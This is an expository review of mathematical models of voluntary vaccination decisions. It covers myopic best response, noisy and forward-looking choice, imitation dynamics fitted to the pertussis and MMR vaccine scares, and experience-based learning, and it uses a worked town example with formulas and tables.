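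To see whether coverage settles, Cornforth and colleagues plot next season's risk against this season's. The two are equal at the equilibrium, and risk that starts nearby moves closer to it if the average slope of the curve there is between −1 and 1, which is the same condition as for the multiplier in the town. For intermediate levels of contagiousness the slope is too steep, and the population alternates between two states. In one, everyone but the least connected people vaccinates, and in the other only the most connected do. When people remember only one season, the model never produces a cycle longer than two seasons.

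Influenza vaccine coverage rose quickly in the 1980s and 1990s and then levelled off, without the cycles seen under myopic best response. Cornforth and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between coverage in one year and coverage two years later, or at any other gap up to five years. They doubt that influenza is too mildly contagious for cycles, and think the model's decision rule is more likely to be wrong. People may use other information, misjudge their risk, or respond less sharply to small differences than the rule assumes.

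They also tested longer memory, with perceived risk as a weighted average of past seasons that gives recent ones more weight. The longer the memory, the smaller the swings, until coverage settles at the equilibrium. The swings shrink because people with different numbers of contacts start vaccinating at different levels of perceived risk, so a modest change in that risk changes only some people's decisions. Longer memory would not stop the swings if people were identical and always chose their exact best response. If the town's residents gave half the weight to last season and half to their earlier estimate, they would all vaccinate for two seasons, all stop in the third, and have a full epidemic every third year.

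The lack of cycles is therefore good evidence that people do not all revise their choices at once using last year's figures. It does not show which rule they follow instead, because staggered revision, noisy choices, and long memory in a varied population would each produce steady coverage.

### When people revise one at a time

Game theorists often let one randomly chosen player revise their strategy at each step, so that players cannot overshoot by switching all at once. The standard logit model works this way. *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* (2012) studies the "all-logit" alternative, in which everyone revises simultaneously.

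Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2023), in *From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics*, prove a general result about exact best response when people revise one by one. Their population contains anticoordinators, who vaccinate while coverage is at or below a personal threshold, and coordinators, who vaccinate once coverage reaches a personal threshold, perhaps because the vaccine then seems safe or normal. A myopic rationalist in the town is an anticoordinator with a threshold of about 0.554. Earlier work had shown that a finite population of anticoordinators either settles or ends up switching between two states, while a mixture of both types can fluctuate forever.

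Aghaeeyan and Ramazi show that these fluctuations vanish as the population grows, if the share of each type stays the same. They replace the random sequence of individual decisions with a continuous equation for the average change in each group, and prove that this equation always leads to an equilibrium. A theorem on random processes then implies that a very large population spends almost all its time close to one of these equilibria, and that the swings in coverage shrink to zero with probability one. In simulations of a mixed population of 30 to 3,840 people, with 100 runs at each size, the gap between the highest and lowest coverage narrowed as the population grew, until the two met.

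In the town, each resident who revises changes coverage by 0.001, and the next one sees the updated figure. When coverage passes 0.554, the next resident to revise declines the vaccine, so the overshoot is one person. In a city of a million, that is a millionth of the population.

The proof assumes that everyone mixes with everyone else and that thresholds never change, though a more contagious strain of influenza would shift the thresholds between years. It also assumes that one person revises at a time, and this assumption matters most. If a tenth of the population revises before each season, the overshoot can be up to a tenth of the population, whatever the population's size. Influenza vaccination falls between one-at-a-time and simultaneous revision. People get vaccinated on different days through the autumn, but they learn the season's infection risk only afterwards, so people deciding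 in October and November may be reacting to the same risk figure from an earlier season.

### Noisy choices and a lasting vaccine

When a vaccine gives lifelong protection, noise in people's choices can eliminate the disease as well as steady coverage. *Disease Control through Voluntary Vaccination Decisions Based on the Smoothed Best Response* (Xu and Cressman, 2014) adds vaccination by the logit rule, which it calls the smoothed best response, to an SIR model with births and deaths. Recovery also protects for life. In each unit of time, a share φ of susceptible people decide whether to vaccinate. They compare the cost of vaccination, α, with the rate at which susceptible people are currently catching the disease.

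Suppose the disease has almost disappeared. The current risk is then zero, and a person who decides still vaccinates with probability 1/(1 + exp(kα)), written s₀ here. Those vaccinations keep the susceptible share of the population at d/(d + φs₀), where d is the death rate, so a new case infects an average of

R0 × d/(d + φs₀)

people. Xu and Cressman prove that the disease-free state is stable if this number is below one. If it is above one, the disease-free state is unstable, and a stable state exists in which the disease persists.

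In one of their examples, R0 is 1.25, d is 0.13, φ is 0.1, the cost is 0.01 and the sensitivity is 2. With these values, nearly half of the people deciding whether to vaccinate do so even when there is no disease. Each new case then infects only 0.91 others, so the disease dies out. Under exact best response with the same values, the disease persists because nobody vaccinates once the current risk falls below the cost. Births then refill the susceptible group and infections rise again. People switch between vaccinating and refusing until the infection rate settles at the level where the risk equals the cost. If the cost is high enough, nobody ever vaccinates.

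The ranking reverses if vaccination has no cost. Exact best-responders then vaccinate at every opportunity as long as any infection remains, while about half of the noisy ones decline when infections are rare. Xu and Cressman give an example in which the disease dies out among exact best-responders but persists among noisy ones.

Xu and Cressman suggest that too much information may be bad for epidemic control, since higher sensitivity makes elimination harder whenever the vaccine has a cost. The mathematics is sound, but the policy conclusion depends heavily on the logit rule. In the model, disease disappears because some people vaccinate against their own interest, and the rule makes errors symmetric around indifference. Confused people may do nothing, which would lower coverage. The parameter values are also only illustrative, since people in the elimination example die of other causes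 faster than infected people recover.

Noise can still eliminate a more realistic disease, because lifelong vaccinations accumulate. With an R0 of 15 and a lifespan of 70 years, the formula requires about 20% of susceptible people to vaccinate each year when there is no disease. Influenza vaccinations do not accumulate, and under the logit rule fewer than half of people choose a costly vaccine when the risk of infection is zero, so the town's residents could never reach 60% coverage without an epidemic.

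### Looking ahead

People who compare only today's infection rate with the cost of a vaccine that protects for life ignore most of the vaccine's benefit. Hota, Maitra and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning to Mitigate Epidemic Risks* that a model with vaccination therefore needs forward-looking people. They note that myopic models often add a term for the risk of future infection, which is a rough substitute for foresight.

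Their "dynamic population game" models an outbreak in which some infected people have no symptoms. Each day, people choose whether to vaccinate, get tested, or meet up to five others. They revise by a logit rule, but the payoff includes discounted expected future rewards. A reward 30 days away counts for about 4% of its value with a daily discount factor of 0.9, and 97% with a factor of 0.999. In the simulations, the more far-sighted population vaccinated and tested more and had a much smaller peak of infection. When people who knew they had recovered or been vaccinated were free from restrictions, total social activity was similar in both populations.

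Faster revision made people's choices swing more in these simulations, as it does in the town, but it also lowered the peak of infection. People who revise quickly during an outbreak respond to current information, while the town's residents respond to an epidemic that is already over.

The far-sighted people in Hota and colleagues' game are still myopic in one respect, because they value their own future as if the current state of the epidemic and everyone else's behaviour will continue. A mean field game drops that assumption. It has so many players that no single one affects the outcome, and each player responds to the whole future course of the epidemic, which must in turn be the course that all the players' choices produce.

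*Modeling Epidemic Spread with Strategic Vaccination and Socialization* (Liu and Dayanıklı, 2026) uses such a game to study people who choose how much to socialise and how intensively to seek vaccination. Liu and Dayanıklı prove that at equilibrium people seek vaccination at the maximum rate up to a cut-off time and then stop. If vaccination is too expensive for its efficacy, they never start.

The proof is based on the expected cost that a susceptible person faces from now until the end of the period, including the cost of possible infection. Seeking vaccination is worthwhile while this expected cost exceeds a threshold, the cost of vaccination divided by its efficacy. Liu and Dayanıklı show that, before the end of the period, being susceptible is always better than being infected. The expected cost must therefore be falling whenever it equals the threshold, so it cannot rise back above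 it later.

Their simulation of an 80-day outbreak shows how looking ahead differs from reacting to current risk. The critical level is 0.2, and an early infection means a loss of about 7. At the start, 1% of the population has the disease, and a susceptible person has about a 0.3% chance of catching it that day, which gives an expected loss of about 0.02. Someone who counted only that day's risk would refuse the vaccine until roughly 9% of the population had the disease at once, whereas someone who looks ahead expects a large outbreak and seeks vaccination from the first day.

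People who look ahead still free-ride. In *Recent Advances in Modeling and Control of Epidemics* (2023), Roy, Singh and Narahari report that self-interested people in an earlier mean field game by Doncel, Gast and Gaujal always stop vaccinating sooner than would minimise the cost to the population. Liu and Dayanıklı found that stricter distancing rules for infected people shrank the outbreak so much that nobody vaccinated.

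The cut-off result also has limits. In the model, immunity does not fade and infections after the last day carry no penalty, so the reason to vaccinate disappears as the end approaches. The proof that an equilibrium exists requires a sufficiently short period and a smaller penalty for vaccination than for infection. Players must also foresee the whole epidemic correctly, which is hard to do in the first weeks of a new disease.

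### When myopia is a fair simplification

Myopia is most reasonable for a vaccine that lasts one season. Vaccinating this autumn leaves a person's options next autumn almost unchanged, so ignoring later years does them little harm. They still make an error by using last season's risk as a forecast, but it is small when coverage changes slowly. At a steady equilibrium the risk is the same every year, so the error disappears and myopic and forward-looking people make the same choice. A modeller who wants only the long-run coverage can therefore often use the myopic rule, provided that the population settles at an equilibrium.

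Myopic best response is a poor guide to timing. If many people revise their choices together, the rule predicts large swings that would disappear if people expected others to react. With a lifelong vaccine, people who follow the rule exactly stop vaccinating as soon as a disease disappears, although a child born that year may be exposed to it a decade later. Bauch and Earn avoided this by having parents respond to the lifetime risk of infection instead of the current risk.

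During an outbreak, people who look only at today's cases vaccinate too late, as in the 80-day example. But they also ignore the value of waiting for news of side effects, which pushes them to vaccinate too early. A myopic model of a new vaccine may therefore predict uptake that is too fast or too slow.

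## Updating by copying people who did better

A myopic rationalist in the town must know the infection risk, which is 0.37 when half the residents vaccinate, to decide whether a vaccine that costs 0.2 is worth having. Few people know that figure, but many have a cousin who skipped the vaccine and stayed well, or a colleague who caught influenza and spent a week in bed. A success-based learner uses this kind of information, comparing their own payoff with that of someone they meet. If the two made different choices, the learner may switch, with a probability that grows with the difference in payoffs.

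In some models, the learner compares the prospects of each option, such as the current risk of infection against the risk of the vaccine. In others, the learner compares what happened to the two people last season. Comparing prospects leads the town to the Nash coverage of 55%, while comparing outcomes can leave it at about 45%.

### Bauch's imitation equation

Bauch's 2005 model concerns parents who decide whether to vaccinate a newborn, and they compare prospects. Chang, Piraveenan and Prokopenko (2019), in *The Effects of Imitation Dynamics on Vaccination Behaviours in SIR-Network Model*, set out its equation step by step. In slightly simpler symbols it is

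dx/dt = k x(1 − x)(hI − v)

Here x is the share of parents who vaccinate, I is the share of the population currently infected, and k is the speed of copying. The perceived cost of the vaccine is v, and h converts I into a perceived cost of going unvaccinated. The last bracket is the payoff gain from vaccinating. When this gain is positive, more parents switch to vaccination than away from it.

The factor x(1 − x) is the probability that a randomly chosen parent does not vaccinate (1 − x) and meets one who does (x). It is 0.25 when half of parents vaccinate and about 0.01 when 1% do, so the same payoff gain changes behaviour about 25 times more slowly at 1%. If k times the payoff gain stays at 0.5 a year, the vaccinating share takes about nine years to grow from 1% to 50%, and another nine to reach 99%.

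At x = 0 the product is zero because there are no vaccinators to copy, so coverage stays at zero however dangerous the disease becomes. Coverage also stays constant when everyone vaccinates, because there are no non-vaccinators to copy. Between these extremes, coverage is constant only at the level of infection where hI = v, which leaves parents indifferent between vaccinating and not.

Coverage may never settle at its equilibrium. While infection is above the level at which parents are indifferent between vaccinating and not, they keep switching to vaccination, even if coverage is already above equilibrium. Vaccinating newborns reduces the number of susceptible people only gradually, so infection responds late. When it drops below the indifference level, parents begin to copy non-vaccinators, and susceptible children accumulate until the next epidemic.

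Combining the equation with an SIR model that includes births gives a simple condition for these swings to die out:

k h x* < β

where x* is the resting share of vaccinators and β is the contagion rate. Fast copying therefore causes lasting oscillations, and so does a strong response to infection (a high h). Slow copiers barely change their behaviour during any one epidemic, so the swings fade. In a version where immunity can be partial or temporary, Doutor, Castelhano and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation dynamics in vaccination under partial and temporary immune protection*, found chaotic as well as regular oscillations when copying was fast.

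### The whooping cough scare

In 1974 the British media began to report alleged harm from the whole-cell pertussis vaccine. Coverage in England and Wales fell to 30% by 1978 and did not recover to 91% until 1992, according to Fu, Zhuo and Chen (2025), *Social imitation dynamics of vaccination driven by vaccine effectiveness and beliefs*. Few models will match such a long fall and recovery, which makes it a more useful test than steady coverage, which almost any model can be adjusted to match.

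*A Model for Predicting Time Evolution of Vaccine Uptake* (Bauch, 2005), an early conference paper, set a model's parameters using data from before the scare and compared the model's behaviour with what followed. Coverage recovered about three times as slowly as it had fallen. The model correctly predicted that recovery would be slower than the decline, but overestimated the difference, with recovery about five times as slow.

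Bauch and Bhattacharyya (2012), in *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold*, tested more fully whether copying and a response to disease incidence were both needed to explain the data, or whether coverage simply followed the public's changing view of the vaccine. They drew five possible curves for the perceived risk of the vaccine, ranging from one that jumps suddenly and then declines in a straight line to one that rises gradually, levels off and gradually falls. For each curve they fitted four models: one with both copying and a response to incidence, two with only one of these, and one with neither. They scored the fits with the corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc), which rewards accuracy and penalises extra parameters.

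The model with both copying and a response to incidence performed better than the others for the four simpler curves. Copying explained why vaccine coverage took four or five years to reach its lowest point although the press reports were immediate. The response to incidence explained small rises in vaccine coverage after epidemics in the 1980s. Without copying, parents in the model reacted too quickly to small changes in infection, and vaccine coverage became far more erratic than in the data.

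The fifth curve, which has five adjustable parameters, is a problem for this conclusion. With it, the model with neither mechanism did best in three of four comparisons across the pertussis scare and the later MMR vaccine scare. Bauch and Bhattacharyya reply that a curve with enough parameters can always fit the data without explaining it. That is fair, but nobody measured how perceived risk changed, so the coverage data cannot rule out that parents' opinions followed such a curve.

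To test the model more strictly than by fit alone, Bauch and Bhattacharyya fitted it to only the early years of the pertussis scare and used it to predict the later ones. With data only up to 1977, its predictions were widely scattered and wrong. Once the data included the first large epidemic, in 1978, the model predicted coverage and cases fairly well up to 1988, even though the data did not yet show whether coverage had reached its lowest point. It predicted the next epidemic, and the rise in coverage that followed, a year too early.

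| | Pertussis scare | MMR scare |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the media reports | 1974 | 1998 |
| Estimated rise in perceived vaccine risk | 27-fold (95% interval 19 to 35) | 3.9-fold (3.1 to 4.6) |
| First year of data that gives good predictions | 1978 | 2005 |
| What made prediction possible | A large epidemic | A clear recovery in coverage |

The model was less useful for MMR. Measles cases were few and irregular until late in the scare, and a model without chance events describes such outbreaks poorly. Coverage was already recovering by 2005, so the prediction extended only four more years.

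The estimates of perceived risk also depend on the model being correct. If the model produces too large an epidemic in some years, it can still be fitted to coverage by raising the perceived risk of the vaccine in those years. The 27-fold rise may therefore partly reflect errors in the disease model. Bauch and Bhattacharyya suggest measuring perceived risk with surveys soon after a scare begins, which would test the model more rigorously and might allow earlier predictions.

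### What copying leaves out

In *The influence of social norms on the dynamics of vaccinating behaviour*, Oraby, Thampi and Bauch (2014) fitted the imitation model to pertussis data from the United Kingdom. It matched the data from 1971 to 1988 fairly well. When they extended the period to 1967–2010, it predicted too little vaccination after 1990 and a large epidemic in the 2000s that did not occur. This happened because the hI term in the payoff gain is zero when infection disappears, so vaccinating seems to have only a downside and copying spreads refusal.

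Oraby and colleagues added social pressure, which makes each choice more attractive as more people make it. This adds a term δ(2x − 1) to the payoff gain, where δ is the strength of the pressure. The term favours vaccination when more than half of parents vaccinate and refusal when fewer do. With it, the model matched both the scare and the quiet decades that followed, and its AICc improved from −144 to −160. Full coverage with no disease becomes stable if δ exceeds the perceived cost of the vaccine.

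The same pressure can keep coverage low. For some values of δ, a severe enough vaccine scare pushes the population to a state where refusal is the norm, and coverage stays at zero after the fears have faded. Oraby and colleagues think no country has reached this state, but they compare it with small, close-knit communities that have kept very low coverage through repeated outbreaks.

Parents also hear from doctors and health authorities. d’Onofrio, Manfredi and Poletti (2012), in *The Interplay of Public Intervention and Private Choices*, added this public information to the imitation equation:

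dx/dt = k(1 − x)[x(hI − v) + g]

The new term g measures the strength of public information. This information reaches non-vaccinators whether or not they know a vaccinator, so the term has no factor x and coverage can grow from zero. If the disease disappears, coverage settles at g/v instead of collapsing, where v is the perceived cost of the vaccine, or at 100% if g is greater than v. To keep measles out when the critical coverage is 94%, g must be at least 0.94v. Public information also limits oscillations to cases where parents respond strongly to infection and copy at an intermediate speed.

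d'Onofrio and colleagues studied Italy, where measles vaccination was voluntary and average coverage was 56% in 1996, 77% in 2003 and 90% in 2008. They treated the 1996 figure as the equilibrium without public information and the 2008 figure as the equilibrium with it, and argued that this explains the rise better than copying alone. The evidence is weak because they had too few data to fit the behavioural parameters. In the same years Italy also began to offer the vaccine free alongside compulsory ones, so g represents easier access as well as information.

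### Copying what actually happened

Most imitation models of influenza vaccination use a pairwise rule based on the Fermi function from physics. After the season, person i meets a random person j and adopts j's choice with probability

1/(1 + exp(−b(payoff of j − payoff of i)))

where b, the strength of selection, plays the same part as the sensitivity k in the logit rule. If b is large, people almost always copy someone who did better and almost never copy someone who did worse. Unlike in the logit rule, the payoffs are realised ones, meaning what each person actually experienced.

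With a perfect vaccine, a person ends the season with one of three payoffs: −c if vaccinated, −1 if unvaccinated and ill, or 0 if unvaccinated and well (a successful free-rider). Coverage can change only when a vaccinated person and an unvaccinated person compare payoffs.

- When a vaccinated person meets a free-rider, the vaccinated one switches with probability 1/(1 + exp(−bc)) and the free-rider with probability 1/(1 + exp(bc)). The difference is a net movement away from vaccination of tanh(bc/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that rises from 0 towards 1.
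- When a vaccinated person meets someone who fell ill, the same calculation gives a net movement towards vaccination of tanh(b(1 − c)/2).

A share q of the unvaccinated fell ill and a share 1 − q did not, so from one season to the next coverage changes by

p(1 − p)[q tanh(b(1 − c)/2) − (1 − q) tanh(bc/2)]

Setting this to zero gives the infection risk at equilibrium:

q = tanh(bc/2) / [tanh(bc/2) + tanh(b(1 − c)/2)]

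When selection is weak, tanh(z) is nearly equal to z, and the formula reduces to q = c, the Nash result. When selection is very strong, both tanh terms are 1, and q = 1/2 regardless of c. The table shows the effect in the town, where c = 0.2.

| Strength of selection b | Infection risk if unvaccinated | Coverage | Share of the town infected | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.20 | 55.4% | 8.9% | 0.20 |
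| 1 | 0.21 | 55.2% | 9.3% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 51.7% | 15.7% | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 47.6% | 22.7% | 0.32 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 44.5% | 27.7% | 0.37 |

The town does worse as its residents become better at copying success. Under strong selection, people copy whoever did better, however small the difference. A vaccinated resident who meets a healthy free-rider drops the vaccine to save 0.2, just as reliably as a resident who fell ill and meets a vaccinated one takes it up to save 0.8. These two kinds of switching balance when half of the unvaccinated fall ill. Lucky free-riders are persuasive role models because others see their good result but not the risk they took.

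In simulations of a flu-like infection, Fu, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2011) found that strong imitation can lower vaccination and enlarge epidemics (*Imitation Dynamics of Vaccination Behaviour on Social Networks*). The Harvard Gazette's *Vaccine vacuum* (2010) reported that it could reduce vaccination by up to 14% and make the epidemic four times as large. People in the model who kept to their own decision regardless of their friends' results did better on average.

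The effect disappears if people compare average results. A resident who knew the average payoffs of the vaccinated and the unvaccinated would compare −c with −q. The net movement would then be proportional to tanh(b(q − c)/2), which is zero only at q = c, however strong the selection. The low coverage therefore comes from judging an option by one person's luck and treating a small loss like a large one. It also requires c to be below 0.5. If c is above 0.5, strong selection still gives q = 1/2, which is now less than c, so coverage is higher than at the Nash equilibrium. With c = 0.8, it would be 44.5% instead of 19.5%.

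Copying is steadier than best response. Suppose half the town vaccinates, selection is very strong and everyone makes a comparison each season. Coverage goes from 50% to 43.6% and then to 44.5%, where it stays. Under best response it would swing between 0 and 100%. At most a quarter of the residents can be non-vaccinators who meet a vaccinator, which limits how far coverage can move in a season. By the stability formula of Xin and colleagues, the equilibrium under very strong selection becomes unstable only when R0 is above about 12. But copying is slow when few people vaccinate. If only ten residents are vaccinated at the start, coverage takes about nine seasons to reach 44%, whereas under myopic best response everyone would vaccinate in the next season.

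Very strong selection also seems to predict too little influenza vaccination. With an R0 of 1.3, typical of seasonal influenza, only 42% of people fall ill even if nobody vaccinates. Because that is below one half, copying drives coverage to zero, however low the relative cost of vaccination, whereas roughly half of Americans get an influenza vaccine. The Nash calculation also predicts too little coverage, about 20% at a relative cost of one-twelfth, but not zero.

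### Open-minded copying

Xin and colleagues argue that the poor result depends on the Fermi function itself. They replace the 1 in its denominator with a number α of at least 1:

1/(α + exp(−b(payoff of j − payoff of i)))

They describe a high α as open-mindedness and split the rule into two stages. Each season a person considers copying someone else with probability 1/α. A person who considers it then adopts the other's choice with probability α/(α + exp(−b × payoff difference)), which is high unless that choice turned out much worse. With b = 10, a person in the town who is considering copying switches with the following probabilities.

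| Who copies whom | α = 1 (Fermi rule) | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated person copies a healthy free-rider | 88% | 99.9% |
| Healthy free-rider copies a vaccinated person | 12% | 93% |
| Infected person copies a vaccinated person | 99.97% | Almost 100% |
| Vaccinated person copies an infected person | 0.03% | 3% |

With α = 100, a free-rider will try the vaccine although it costs a little more, and the only person who firmly refuses to switch is a vaccinated person who meets someone who fell ill. Meetings with free-riders now have almost no effect on coverage, but meetings with infected people still have a large one. Coverage in the town rises from 47.6% to 58.6%, and the share infected falls from 22.7% to 2.7%. Xin and colleagues prove that if vaccination costs less than half as much as infection, coverage can come as close as desired to the critical level when b is large enough and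 α is large enough relative to b.

The result depends on how people treat a small loss. Under the Fermi rule with strong selection, people respond as strongly to a loss of 0.2 as to a loss of 0.8, while open-minded people ignore the small loss and react to the large one. Xin and colleagues show that the frequency of copying alone does not change the equilibrium, but it does affect how long the town takes to approach it. The town needs about 60 seasons to close half of a small gap to the equilibrium if only one resident in a hundred considers copying each season, and two or three seasons if everybody does.

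There is little evidence that people are this open-minded. Xin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people played a prisoner's dilemma and could imitate one another. Its estimates translate into an α of about 1.1 for switching from cooperation to defection and 0.45 for switching back, both far below 100. The experiment did support a more flexible formula than the plain Fermi function. But the game involved no risk of illness, so the value of α for vaccination remains unknown.

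### Copying on networks

People catch infections from their friends and relatives, and also copy them more than they copy strangers. In the 2011 simulations, Fu and colleagues found that a social network made vaccination widespread over a range of low vaccination costs, but that coverage plummeted past a critical cost. They compare this pattern with historical cases where coverage was high enough for herd immunity for some time and then fell rapidly.

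Ndeffo Mbah, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Imitation on Vaccination Behavior in Social Contact Networks*, used three networks of 5,000 people. One was modelled on contact patterns in Vancouver, one gave people similar numbers of contacts, and one had a few people with very many. They set the contagiousness so that, without vaccination, an epidemic would infect 90% of each network. They varied the proportion of people who maximised their perceived payoff, while the rest imitated a neighbour by the Fermi rule.

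Imitation raised coverage when the vaccine was cheap and lowered it when the vaccine was expensive. The effect was largest in the network with a few highly connected people. These people are at the highest risk of infection, so they tend to vaccinate, and neighbours with few contacts copy them. Imitation never made outbreaks smaller, even when it raised coverage, and at intermediate vaccine costs it made them larger.

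The explanation is that copying creates clusters of vaccinated and unvaccinated people. An extra vaccination inside a well-protected cluster prevents few infections, while the disease can still spread through the unvaccinated clusters. Clustering did the most damage when coverage was close to the herd immunity threshold. A health authority that looked only at average coverage would then overestimate how safe the population was.

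The 2012 results of Ndeffo Mbah and colleagues seem to contradict the 2011 simulations of Fu and colleagues in one respect. When Ndeffo Mbah and colleagues made imitators more responsive to payoffs, by raising b from 5 to 15, coverage moved towards the level that payoff maximisers would choose. In the 2011 simulations, coverage fell below that level when imitators were more responsive. The two models use the same switching formula but different payoffs. Imitators in the 2012 model compare perceived payoffs, which they estimate from the number of unvaccinated neighbours, so they are not misled by someone who skipped vaccination and happened to avoid infection, whereas imitators in the 2011 model rely on such individual cases.

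*Vaccination dilemma on an evolving social network* (2019) shows that vaccination on a network whose links change over time is equivalent to vaccination in a well-mixed population with a different R0. Under strong selection, coverage can be higher than in the original well-mixed population. This fits the equilibrium formula, in which strong selection holds the infection risk at one half, so a higher R0 requires more vaccination.

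### Why coverage may not come back

Vaccine coverage shows hysteresis when it depends on its own past, so that restoring the old costs does not restore the old coverage. Fu and colleagues (2025) looked for hysteresis in a population of success-based learners with a leaky vaccine, which cuts the chance of infection at each exposure by 40%. The population is well mixed and, like the town, has 1,000 people and an R0 of 2.5. People compare realised payoffs, and the strength of selection is 1.

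At this strength, if everyone vaccinates at first, their equation keeps coverage at 100% as long as the relative cost stays below about 0.19. Above that, coverage falls to zero. Vaccination returns only if the cost drops below about 0.15 and a few people are still vaccinating for others to copy. Between the two values, coverage can be either zero or 100%, depending on its history.

The loop arises mainly because the vaccine is leaky, and a leaky vaccine can be worth more to each person when others take it too, as Augsburger and colleagues found. Here it lowers a person's risk of infection by about 15 percentage points if nobody else vaccinates (from 89% to 74%) and by about 18 points if everybody does (from 77% to 58%). Myopic rationalists would therefore show almost the same loop, between relative costs of 0.155 and 0.184. Copying adds the slow start, because a population that has nearly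 abandoned the vaccine has few vaccinated people to learn from.

Fu and colleagues then placed 2,500 people on a square grid, where each person could infect and copy only their four neighbours, and raised the vaccine's effectiveness to 80%. Coverage became much more sensitive to the cost of vaccination. It switched abruptly between full vaccination and none when that cost was only one or two hundredths of the cost of infection, because vaccinated and unvaccinated people formed clusters.

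Fu and colleagues gave 50 of the 2,500 people (2%) a fixed fear of the vaccine, modelled as an extra perceived cost of 0.1, and the cost at which coverage collapsed fell by more than half. Neighbours without this fear copied the refusals. When beliefs could spread and change like behaviour, the effect was much smaller, even though half the population began with the fear. The fearful group never exceeded 6% at equilibrium, because people who saw vaccinated neighbours do well could give up their fear as well as their refusal.

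The exact thresholds on the grid may be unreliable. With a selection strength of 1, a person copies a neighbour who did better by 0.01 with a probability of 50.25%, which is close to chance. Some of the sudden shifts may therefore come from random effects spreading through a small grid. The comparison between fixed and changeable beliefs is more informative because both simulations used the same grid and the same rule.

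## Updating from one's own past seasons

When copying is strong, a vaccinated resident of the town may drop the vaccine after meeting one neighbour who skipped it and stayed well. A resident who learns from experience relies only on their own past seasons, giving older ones less weight.

The two kinds of learner differ most when coverage is very low. If nobody vaccinates in a town of success-based learners, coverage stays at zero. In a town of experience-based learners, about 89% catch the disease, and with the memory that Vardavas and colleagues assume for influenza, about 27% of the town vaccinates the next season in response to their own illness.

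Modellers call this reinforcement learning, because a good result strengthens the choice that led to it. In *Evolutionary vaccination dynamics under higher-order reinforcement pressure* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people instead copy others, and "reinforcement" means that additional peers support the choice they copy.

### The experience score

Vardavas and colleagues give each person a score, V, which records how useful vaccination has seemed. At the end of a season the person multiplies the old score by a memory parameter s, between 0 and 1, and adds 1 if vaccination helped or would have helped:

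new V = sV + 1 if vaccination was worthwhile

new V = sV if it was unnecessary

A vaccinated person thinks the vaccine was worthwhile if there was an epidemic that season, while an unvaccinated person thinks it would have been worthwhile only if they fell ill.

After many seasons the highest possible score is 1/(1 − s), and dividing the score by this maximum gives a target probability of vaccinating. An adaptability parameter ε sets how far the person moves towards the target each year:

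new probability = (1 − ε) × old probability + ε × target

The main simulations use s = 0.7 and ε = 1, so people move all the way to the target and a season loses half its weight in 1.9 years. The table follows one person who starts with a score of 2, 60% of the maximum of 3.33.

| Season | Choice | What happened | New score | Chance of vaccinating next season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No vaccine | Caught influenza | 2.40 | 72% |
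| 2 | Vaccine | Epidemic | 2.68 | 80% |
| 3 | Vaccine | Epidemic | 2.88 | 86% |
| 4 | Vaccine | No epidemic | 2.01 | 60% |
| 5 | No vaccine | Stayed well | 1.41 | 42% |
| 6 | No vaccine | Stayed well in an epidemic | 0.99 | 30% |

The person avoided illness in season 6 only by luck, but the score falls exactly as it did after season 5, which was quiet. With an adaptability of 0.5, the illness in season 1 would have raised the chance of vaccinating only to 66%.

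The relative cost c does not appear in these formulas. Vardavas and colleagues assume that the vaccine carries no risk, and a vaccinated person gives it full credit in any epidemic, however small. People who learn from experience therefore keep moving towards vaccination at coverages where a myopic rationalist, who weighs a small risk of infection against a cost of 0.2, would already have stopped.

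The idea comes from a 1994 puzzle by the economist W. B. Arthur. Each week, people decide whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only when it is not crowded. They cannot work out the attendance in advance, so they guess from past weeks. Breban, Vardavas and Blower, in *Inductive Reasoning Games as Influenza Vaccination Models*, compare the crowding limit with the critical coverage. They also note that someone who stays at home always regrets it if the bar was quiet, whereas an unvaccinated person may escape infection in an epidemic and have no regrets.

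### A slow climb and a sudden collapse

Averaging the scores over a large population gives a simple rule for coverage. While coverage is below the critical level, every vaccinated person gains a point, and so does everyone who falls ill. With ε = 1 and a long history of seasons,

next season's coverage = p + (1 − s)(1 − p)q(p)

The epidemic infects a share (1 − p)q(p) of the population. With s = 0.7, coverage rises each season by 30% of that share. At or above the critical coverage, there is no epidemic and nobody gains a point, so coverage drops to s times its previous level.

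As coverage approaches the threshold, epidemics shrink and fewer people learn from illness, so coverage rises more slowly. Average coverage never quite reaches 60%, but individual choices are partly random, and eventually slightly more people than usual vaccinate. Coverage passes 60%, there is no epidemic, and everyone concludes that the vaccine was unnecessary. The next season coverage falls to about 42% and a severe epidemic follows. In a simulated population of 100,000, Vardavas and colleagues found that this happened about once every 35 years.

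Vardavas, Breban and Blower pointed out in *The Vaccinee's Dilemma and Influenza Epidemics*, an earlier version of the study, that a campaign can therefore backfire. If extra publicity lifts coverage from 59% to 61% one autumn, there is no epidemic that winter, and coverage falls to about 43% the following autumn.

Breban and colleagues estimated the length of the cycle. Let λ be the fraction of the gap between coverage and the threshold that remains after each season. With N people and a critical coverage p_c, a crossing takes roughly

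ln(N p_c)/(−2 ln λ)

seasons. In the simulations λ is 0.84, which gives about 32 seasons for 100,000 people, close to the observed 35. For 300 million people it gives about 55, because random choices cancel out more completely in a larger population.

These figures rely on a simplification by Vardavas and colleagues, who let the infection risk of an unvaccinated person fall in a straight line from 0.8 at zero coverage to zero at 60%. At 50% coverage the line gives a risk of 0.13, whereas the SIR equations for the town give 0.37. The line matches the share of the whole population infected better than it matches the risk to each unvaccinated person. The table shows the recovery from a collapse under each version of the risk.

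| Seasons after the collapse | Coverage, straight-line risk | Share infected | Coverage, SIR risk | Share infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 14% | 42% | 32% |
| 1 | 46% | 10% | 52% | 16% |
| 2 | 49% | 7% | 56% | 7% |
| 3 | 51% | 6% | 58% | 3% |
| 5 | 54% | 3% | 60% | 0.5% |

With the SIR risk, λ is 0.4 and the formula gives a crossing about every six seasons instead of every 35 years. The pattern of climb and collapse remains after this correction, but the collapse is more than twice as severe.

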